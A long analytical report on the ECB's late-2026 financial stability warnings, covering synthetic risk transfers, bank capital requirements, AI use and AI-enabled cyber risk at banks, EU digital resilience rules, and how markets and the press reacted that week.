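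### Synthetic risk transfers

Banks also depend on non-banks for protection against bad loans. In a synthetic risk transfer, a bank keeps its loans but pays an investor to bear some of the losses on them.

In an invented example, a bank has €1 billion of company loans with a risk weight of 100% and must hold capital of 12%, or €120 million. A credit fund agrees to cover the first €80 million of losses. It gives the bank that sum in cash at the start and receives €8 million a year for taking the risk. If the loans lose €30 million, the bank keeps €30 million of the fund's cash. The bank bears losses only on the safer €920 million, and if that part has a risk weight of 15% under the rules, the capital requirement drops to about €17 million. This frees about €103 million of capital for €8 million a year, or just under 8%, which is less than the return many shareholders would want for supplying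 the same amount.

Box 6 of the Review, *Bank reliance on credit protection providers via synthetic risk transfers* (Storz, 2026), examines these deals. *ECB warns of growing risks from €630bn synthetic credit transfer market* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that non-bank investors protect about €630 billion of euro area banks' loans in this way. The Greek news site iefimerida, citing ECB data, reports that Greek and other European banks are turning to such transfers instead of selling loans outright.

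Banks' synthetic securitisation positions more than doubled in four years, according to Buttle (2026), in *Securitisation exposures surge 80% at European banks as risk density falls*. Over the same period, their total securitisation exposures rose by 80% while the risk-weighted amount rose by only 52%, so each euro of exposure became about a sixth less risky by the regulatory measure. The fall may reflect safer assets, or banks may have become better at arranging deals to suit the rules.

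An investor who has paid in cash at the start can't default on the bank, so the main danger comes when the protection expires. If the loans in the example have been renewed and no investor wants to cover them again, the bank must find €103 million of capital. Credit funds are most likely to decline in a recession, when banks can least spare the capital.

If all €630 billion of loans had the terms in the example, the protection would save banks about €65 billion of capital. That estimate is probably too high, since many company loans have risk weights below 100%. Even €65 billion would be under 5% of the large banks' best-quality capital, and the deals do not all expire at once. The banking system therefore looks able to survive a general failure to renew them, though a bank that relied on them heavily might have to cut its lending.

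Cortes, Fernandez Dionis and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view of the worldwide market in *Recycling Risk*, an IMF working paper. They judge that stronger rules and the market's small size have contained the risks for now, but warn that the market could add to leverage and weaken lending standards. Leverage matters because a credit fund may borrow part of its €80 million from another bank. Some of the risk that left the first bank then returns to the banking system, and the first bank's supervisor may not know where it went.

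### The case for lower requirements

Banks and their lobby groups argue that European capital rules are stricter and more complicated than those their competitors face. The complaint became more pressing after American regulators loosened a leverage rule for the largest US banks in late 2025. The first bank above would need €1 billion less capital if authorities lowered its requirement from 12% to 11%, and that €1 billion could support up to €9 billion of extra risk-weighted lending. Lower requirements would also raise shareholders' return on each euro invested, making it easier for European banks to raise money and compete.

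The argument is stronger for some kinds of business than for others. A French investment bank competes with American ones for the same clients, but a Finnish bank selling mortgages mostly competes with other banks under the same rules. The bank could also pay the €1 billion to its shareholders instead of lending more.

In his foreword to the Review, Vujčić credits the reforms since the financial crisis with helping banks withstand past shocks, and says banks have "sizeable capital headroom". If banks already have more capital than they need, a lack of capital is probably not what stops them lending. The ECB also denies that safety comes at the expense of growth. The subtitle of a September supervisory speech, the ECB's *Bank resilience and sustainable growth* (2026), calls resilience and growth "two sides of the same coin".

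The ECB is more sympathetic to complaints about complexity. In December 2025 its Governing Council recommended merging the various capital buffers into two, one that authorities can release and one that they can't. This would make banks' requirements easier to understand, but not necessarily lower.

The point about headroom is weaker than it looks, because banks keep a margin above any requirement. The growth of synthetic risk transfers also weakens the ECB's case. At least some banks evidently find the requirements costly, since a bank with capital to spare would have little reason to pay investors 8% a year to free up more. Even so, banks could bear the cost in late 2026, when profits were high and loan losses low. Authorities that cut the buffers then might have needed a year or more to rebuild them.

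### AI inside banks

Nearly nine in ten of the large banks the ECB supervises already use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). In a speech on 30 September, Lagarde said that most of these uses involve little autonomy, but that AI agents, which work towards a goal largely on their own, are starting to make more of the decisions, such as how to trade.

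She also warned about firms relying on similar models. If twenty banks use the same model to assess borrowers, and it overstates the risk of lending to restaurants, a restaurant rejected by one bank would probably be rejected by the others. In trading, similar models could lead many firms to sell at the same time. Each bank could test its own model carefully and still miss these risks, for the same reason that each of the three bondholders in the earlier example misjudged the price it would get.

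The Review's special feature A, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy* (Weistroffer, 2026), considers AI adoption in both finance and the wider economy. Both matter to banks, which lend to the companies that AI may help or ruin. Banks could lose money on loans whether AI spreads more slowly or more quickly than expected, though different borrowers would be in trouble in each case.

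Cornelia Holthausen, a senior ECB financial stability official, seems more worried about how fast AI is advancing. *AI may be going too far, too fast* (Central Banking, 20 November 2026) reports her warning that rapid advances in AI pose multiple risks to financial stability.

### Cheaper attacks and shared suppliers

The ECB released special feature B, *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Wendelborn, 2026), on the day of Vujčić's speech in Frankfurt. The feature draws on a database of publicly reported cyberattacks, test results for AI models and comparisons of the models' costs, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026). It also uses the reports that banks must file about major incidents.

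They conclude that AI may favour attackers, at least in the near term, because cheap agents make attacks easier to launch, while defenders have to pay for the most advanced models and follow slower, regulated procedures. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one attempted break-in in a thousand succeeds and brings the attacker €200,000. If each attempt takes €500 of a skilled person's time, a success costs €500,000 and the attacker loses money. If an AI agent cuts the cost of an attempt to €50, a success costs €50,000 and the attacker makes €150,000. Banks would then face many more attempts, even if none was more sophisticated than before.

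Restricting access to the most capable models gives defenders only a little time. Anthropic initially limited access to its Mythos model, released in April 2026, because of its cyber abilities. Four months later, Chinese models matched it on simpler cybersecurity tests, though only the most advanced models could manage the harder ones. Users can often download and modify the Chinese models, so their makers have little control over how people use them.

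Past incidents are less alarming. EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026) reports that malicious actions caused a relatively small share of major incidents at euro area banks between early 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, that most incidents had limited impact, and that none has ever become systemic. Most of that period came before Mythos, though. The database of public attacks shows a considerable rise, but part of it may be because the compilers broadened their criteria in February 2023. They also exclude many ransomware attacks carried out for money. The main reason to expect worse is therefore what the models can do in tests.

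The evidence about suppliers is firmer. About one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began at an outside provider, and much of the banks' outsourced technology comes from a few large companies outside the EU. An attack on one of these companies, or a mistake by one, could disrupt many banks at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers worldwide.

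Moving to smaller suppliers might not make banks safer. The ECB acknowledges that the largest providers may have privileged access to advanced AI models and the expertise to use them to protect clients. A bank that leaves an American cloud company for a small European one depends less on a supplier it shares with other banks, but it may be easier to hack.

The ECB wants banks, AI developers, technology companies and authorities to plan for emergencies together and test those plans regularly. It also suggests mapping technology supply chains to find companies that many banks unknowingly depend on, for example because their different suppliers use the same data centre. For the public, it mentions holding enough cash.

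### What banks already have to do

Supervisors had been more demanding in the summer. On 7 July, the ESRB published a warning that frontier AI models with cyber capabilities were a source of systemic risk. Its scenarios included coordinated attacks on payment systems and a gradual loss of confidence in smaller institutions, with misinformation making matters worse, according to Cyprus Mail's *CBC urges stronger cyber resilience amid AI risks* (2026).

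On the same day, ECB Banking Supervision wrote to the chief executives of the banks it supervises directly. FStech's *ECB orders banks to prepare AI cyber defence plans* reports that the banks had until 31 October to submit plans to defend against AI-enabled attacks. The ECB told them to prioritise systems connected to the internet and other exposed technology, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB gives eurozone banks four months to counter AI cyber threats* (2026). At the time, restrictions prevented euro area banks from using models such as Mythos, so they had to prepare for attacks using tools they could not try on their own systems.

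In its latest annual review of banks, the ECB found cyber and technology deficiencies at 92% of lenders and gave nearly three-quarters poor scores, according to Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*. The 92% figure may overstate the problem, because supervisors who examine a large bank's computer systems closely will nearly always find a deficiency. The poor scores are more worrying. Lagarde said on 20 November that the combination of AI and cyber threats kept her awake, as reported in EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026).

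Unlike most of the calls aimed at funds, these have a detailed law behind them. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers banks and most other financial firms. It makes a bank's board responsible for technology risk and requires the bank to:

- send a first report on a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than a day after discovering it;
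- test the systems behind its critical functions every year and, if its supervisor selects it, undergo a simulated attack on its live systems at least every three years;
- keep a register of its technology contracts, and have a plan for leaving any supplier that supports a critical function.

Three years is a long gap between simulated attacks, given that cheaper models can match some of Mythos's capabilities within four months. In November, the European Banking Authority recommended that banks also detect and contain attacks faster, which they can do without predicting what the next model will be capable of.

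DORA also lets EU authorities oversee the suppliers themselves. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies as critical, including the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The authorities can inspect these companies and penalise them for withholding information, but on security they can only make recommendations. If a supplier ignores the recommendations, a bank's supervisor can, as a last resort, order the bank to stop using it. This is hard to do when the supplier runs a large part of the bank's systems, especially if the other banks in the country use it too.

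## How markets, the press and the industry responded

European shares fell sharply in the week of the speech and the Review, but market reports attributed the fall to other causes. The STOXX 600, an index of 600 European companies, had closed at a record 664.14 on Friday 13 November, according to Morningstar's *STOXX Europe 600 Index Ends 1.03% Lower at 644.05* (2026). A week later it stood at 625.65, down 5.8%, according to InfoQuest's *ภาวะตลาดหุ้นยุโรป* (2026), a Thai market report. The Cyprus News Agency (2026) carried a Reuters story in Greek reporting that shares were heading for their largest weekly fall since March.

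### What moved shares that week

The Euro Stoxx 50, which covers 50 large euro area companies, fell on all five days.

| Day | From the ECB | Euro Stoxx 50 | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 16 | Vujčić's speech | −0.6% | Weak US technology shares; worries about inflation and interest rates |
| Tuesday 17 | | −2.1% | Investors wait for Nvidia's results, due that night |
| Wednesday 18 | The Review | −0.9% | Euro area inflation at 4%; fears of slower data centre building; US Federal Reserve minutes in the evening |
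| Thursday 19 | | −0.7% | Anthropic's first day of trading |
| Friday 20 | | −2.8% | Anthropic's shares fall back; expectations of higher US interest rates |

(The figures for Tuesday and Thursday follow from the closing levels on the days around them.)

The two largest falls came on days with neither a speech nor a Review. The index's run of losses also began on the Friday before Vujčić spoke, and European technology shares had been falling since early October.

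The Austrian news agency APA explained Monday's trading without mentioning the ECB's warnings. trend.at's *Europas Leitbörsen schwächer, Euro-Stoxx-50 verliert 0,6%* (2026) carries APA's report, which attributes the trading to weak US markets, interest rates, the approaching Anthropic share sale and a leadership crisis at Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned. APA's closing reports for Wednesday and Friday and InfoQuest's for Friday don't mention the speech or the Review either.

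Wednesday is the best day to look for an immediate effect. Shortly after ten in the morning, the Euro Stoxx 50 was up 0.06%, according to trend.at's *Europas Börsen treten auf der Stelle* (2026). EconoTimes had published a report on the Review by 11:08 Frankfurt time. At midday the index was up 0.28%, according to trend.at's *Europas Leitbörsen wenig verändert* (2026). It later turned down, which the German news agency dpa-AFX attributed to weak American markets in its report *Aktien Europa Schluss* (2026).

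Technology shares held up better than most that day, although the Review had just described them as dangerously dependent on optimism. ASML, the Dutch supplier of chipmaking machines, gained 1.9%, according to trend.at's *Europas Leitbörsen geben weiter nach, Euro-Stoxx-50 -0,9 %* (2026). The mining companies Glencore, Anglo American and Antofagasta lost between 6.1% and 7.9%, partly because investors feared that slower data centre building would reduce demand for copper.

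*Europa-Schluss* (2026) reported that European shares slipped again on Thursday before Anthropic's shares began trading. The company had sold its shares at $83 each. They reached $115 during the day, closed at about $97, and were back near the issue price early on Friday, according to trend.at's *Europas Börsen tiefrot* (2026). InfoQuest put the company's value at about $2 trillion when it listed, and reported that the offering had not eased doubts about the return on the huge sums going into AI.

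European technology shares then had their worst day of the week on Friday, falling almost 7% according to APA and 5.4% according to InfoQuest. APA reported that the chipmaker STMicroelectronics lost 10.5% and ASML 8.7%. Bank, defence and luxury goods shares were among those that fell by more than 2.5%. The banks' fall was only slightly worse than the STOXX 600's 2%, so investors do not seem to have singled them out.

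Interest rates were the other main explanation. The Federal Reserve's minutes showed that Christopher Waller, one of its governors, had pressed for a rise of half a percentage point, twice what markets expected in December. Commerzbank's currency analysts said that markets now assumed three American rate rises by the end of 2027 and two in the euro area. APA's reports on shares cover rates and inflation at length, but not government debt, the second of the ECB's two main risks. By then, France's spread was below its October peak.

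*MÄRKTE EUROPA/Sehr schwach* (2026), the Friday report from Dow Jones's German service, gave another explanation in its headline, which was that funds had to make room for Anthropic. Suppose a global fund with €10 billion and no spare cash wants to put 1% of its money into the company. It has to sell €100 million of other shares, and if 15% of its holdings are European, about €15 million of those sales will probably be of European shares. The ECB makes a similar argument in the Review's special feature on large share offerings. But longer notice periods for withdrawals would not prevent these sales, because no investor has withdrawn money from the fund.

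### Why the market could not settle the question

Share prices respond to news, and the ECB's warning contained little, so flat share prices all week would not have shown that the ECB was wrong or that investors had ignored it. ECB economists had forecast a correction in August, and Vujčić himself said most of the risks were not new. Before Anthropic's listing, Robert Greil, chief strategist at the private bank Merck Finck, told APA that scepticism about technology valuations and the profitability of AI investment had already grown markedly.

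A warning about a rare event should also move prices very little. If the Review had persuaded every investor that the chance of a 30% crash in the next year was 11% instead of 10%, the expected loss would have risen by 0.3 percentage points (1% of 30%). A 0.3% fall in prices would have been half the size of the Euro Stoxx 50's fall on Monday, its quietest day of the week, and nobody could have distinguished it from the effects of Nvidia and the Federal Reserve.

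Any effect of the proposed reforms on market prices would be even harder to detect, because they would take years to become law and would mainly affect the costs of funds and hedge funds, most of which are not listed on a stock exchange. The ECB wouldn't have wanted a large reaction anyway, since a warning that set off a crash would have caused the harm it was meant to prevent.

For similar reasons, the fall that did occur doesn't prove the ECB right. It fits the first part of the ECB's account, in which disappointment about American AI companies spreads to European shares and then to companies outside the technology sector. But the ECB expects much of the spread to come from funds selling assets to repay departing investors, while InfoQuest attributes it to investors' fear that lower AI spending would slow the world economy and hurt businesses that depend on it. Either could push down a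 bank's share price by 2.5%. Share prices can't distinguish between the two explanations, but data on withdrawals from funds would help.

Gold illustrates the difficulty. Another InfoQuest headline that day reported a 4.6% fall in New York. Investors often buy gold when they are frightened, so a large fall might mean that some were selling whatever they could to raise cash. But gold also becomes less attractive when rates are expected to rise, because it pays no interest. InfoQuest attributed the fall to both the expected rate rise and the selling of AI shares.

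The week was also a mild test of the measures Vujčić wanted, because funds can sell shares in large companies quickly even after a fall of 5.8%. It showed little about funds that own property, private loans or rarely traded bonds.

Leveraged funds would have had more trouble. By 20 November European technology shares were more than 16% below their early October high. A hedge fund might have held €100 million of them at the peak, bought with €33 million of its own money and €67 million of loans. A 16% fall would have left it with €84 million of shares and €17 million of its own money. To bring its leverage back to three, it would have had to sell about €32 million of shares. Some funds may have done this in October and November, but a daily report on share prices is unlikely to show it.

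The STOXX 600 ended the week about 5.7% above where it started the year. It had lost some of its earlier gains, but the fall was much smaller than the crash the ECB was concerned about.

### What the press led with

Few outlets led with Vujčić's key message about market-based finance and safeguards.

Morningstar's Dow Jones story came closest, opening with Europe's ambition to raise more money from non-banks and the reasons for it before turning to AI. Jakubowski, writing for FOW, which covers futures and options, opened with leveraged trading in government bonds and repos. The next day, Colliander opened his report for Realtid, a Swedish business site, by saying that the risks of AI now went beyond expensive technology shares to record borrowing, opaque financing and competition with governments for capital.

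Headlines after the Review came out mostly left out the reforms. Euronews led with the comparison between the AI boom and the dotcom bubble. Xinhua listed AI, sovereign debt and geopolitics, and The Brussels Times paired shifts in government debt with turmoil in AI markets. The next day, Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026) covered the Review together with the minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets American interest rates.

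| Outlet | Date | Led with | Space for the reforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morningstar (Dow Jones) | 16 November | Market-based finance and the safeguards it needs | 5 of 20 paragraphs |
| Jakubowski (FOW) | 16 November | Hedge fund leverage limits | Headline and opening sentence |
| Colliander (Realtid) | 17 November | AI risks spreading through finance | 1 of 19 paragraphs |
| Euronews | 18 November | The dotcom parallel | None in the headline or summary |
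| Xinhua | 18 November | AI, sovereign debt and geopolitics | None |
| EconoTimes | 18 November | AI valuations, public debt and geopolitics | The last of 10 paragraphs |
| Central Banking | 19 November | The "AI bubble" | None in the headline or summary |

Even for Dow Jones, only two of the five paragraphs counted describe specific measures. The other three make the general case for safeguards.

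Specialist and national outlets focused on what mattered to their readers. Hedgeweek wrote about hedge funds in government bonds, and the Italian agency Radiocor wrote about who was still buying those bonds, an important question in heavily indebted Italy. Bentzien's German report of the speech included Vujčić's remark that the ECB could again discuss opening its balance sheet to non-banks. The English Dow Jones story leaves this out, though fund managers may have found it the most interesting thing he said.

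The title of the ECB's own press release on the Review has the same imbalance as the news coverage, naming three risks and no reforms. Risks are also easier to report, because most readers know what a falling share price would mean for their savings, while a minimum haircut takes several paragraphs to explain. The European Commission officials who would draft the fund rules can read the ECB's requests directly. But members of parliament have many other things to vote on, and they can easily postpone a reform that few of their voters have heard of.

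### Overhauls, dotcom and subprime

Dow Jones's "overhauls" and FOW's "calls for" are both stronger than Vujčić's quoted words, but "overhauls" describes what the ECB had been requesting since 2024 better than it describes the speech. New powers over whole groups of funds, and a right for ESMA to ask countries for tougher measures, would change EU fund law substantially.

In his one paragraph on the reforms, Colliander writes that the ECB is considering leverage limits for hedge funds, which wrongly implies that it could impose them. National authorities have the power to limit a fund's leverage, and Vujčić was describing what stronger safeguards would involve.

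The dotcom comparison does come from the ECB, but in the speech Vujčić applied it only to the surge in new share offerings by technology companies. The summary of the Euronews article says that these offerings could signal "late-cycle exuberance", while the headline compares the two booms as a whole.

Some translations made the comparison with the dotcom bubble firmer. In the English headline, the ECB draws parallels, while in the German version, Euronews' *EZB warnt* (2026), the AI boom simply resembles the dotcom bubble. In the web address of the Portuguese version, the ECB warns of the risks of an AI bubble. Central Banking also uses "AI bubble" in its headline, although the ECB stops short of calling AI a bubble. A bubble is by definition overpriced, whereas the ECB argues that prices depend on very high earnings that may not arrive.

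Lichtenberg's headline quotes the ECB as seeing "historical parallels" with both the dotcom and subprime bubbles. The subprime comparison comes from Box 3 of the Review. In the passages that Dow Jones quotes, Vujčić criticises "opaque off-balance-sheet financing structures" but doesn't mention subprime mortgages.

The box has a reasonable basis for the subprime comparison, since companies in both periods kept large obligations off their balance sheets. The comparison is mainly useful as a warning that debts can be larger than they look. But "subprime" will probably make readers think of failing banks, and banks have little direct exposure to AI companies, whereas in 2008 they had large exposures to subprime mortgages. The dotcom crash, in which shareholders bore most of the losses, is a better comparison for what the ECB expects to happen first.

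### Replies from the industry and from officials

General news coverage relied almost entirely on the ECB. Dow Jones, Xinhua, EconoTimes and Realtid quoted no fund manager, hedge fund or banker, which made the calls for reform look less disputed than they are.

ICI had already set out its objections in its reply to the ECB, and hedge funds had set out theirs in their October warning about the British repo reforms. The November calls gave them little to answer in detail, because neither the speech nor the Review contained a draft law, a proposed haircut or a deadline for comments. The calls suggested that authorities consider a minimum haircut, but without a specific figure, such as 2%, a trade association can't calculate what it would cost its members.

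Fund managers also had reasons to welcome part of the message. More market-based finance would give them more money to manage, and access to central bank cash would make a panic less dangerous for them. The dispute is over the conditions, so the same firms could support Vujčić's first sentence and oppose his second.

The closest thing to official support that week came from the Federal Reserve's minutes, which Central Banking interpreted as showing similar concerns about AI. The minutes describe a meeting held before Vujčić spoke, so the American officials were not reacting to his speech. That makes the minutes somewhat better evidence for his concerns, though both central banks were watching the same companies and reading much of the same research.

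The Bank of England gave more specific support on 26 November with its finding about hedge funds and French bonds. Neamtu's study of haircuts, published on 25 November, gave evidence against one of the ECB's proposals. Hedge funds are likely to cite the study when the Bank sets out its preferred repo reforms, because they will then have a specific rule to argue about.
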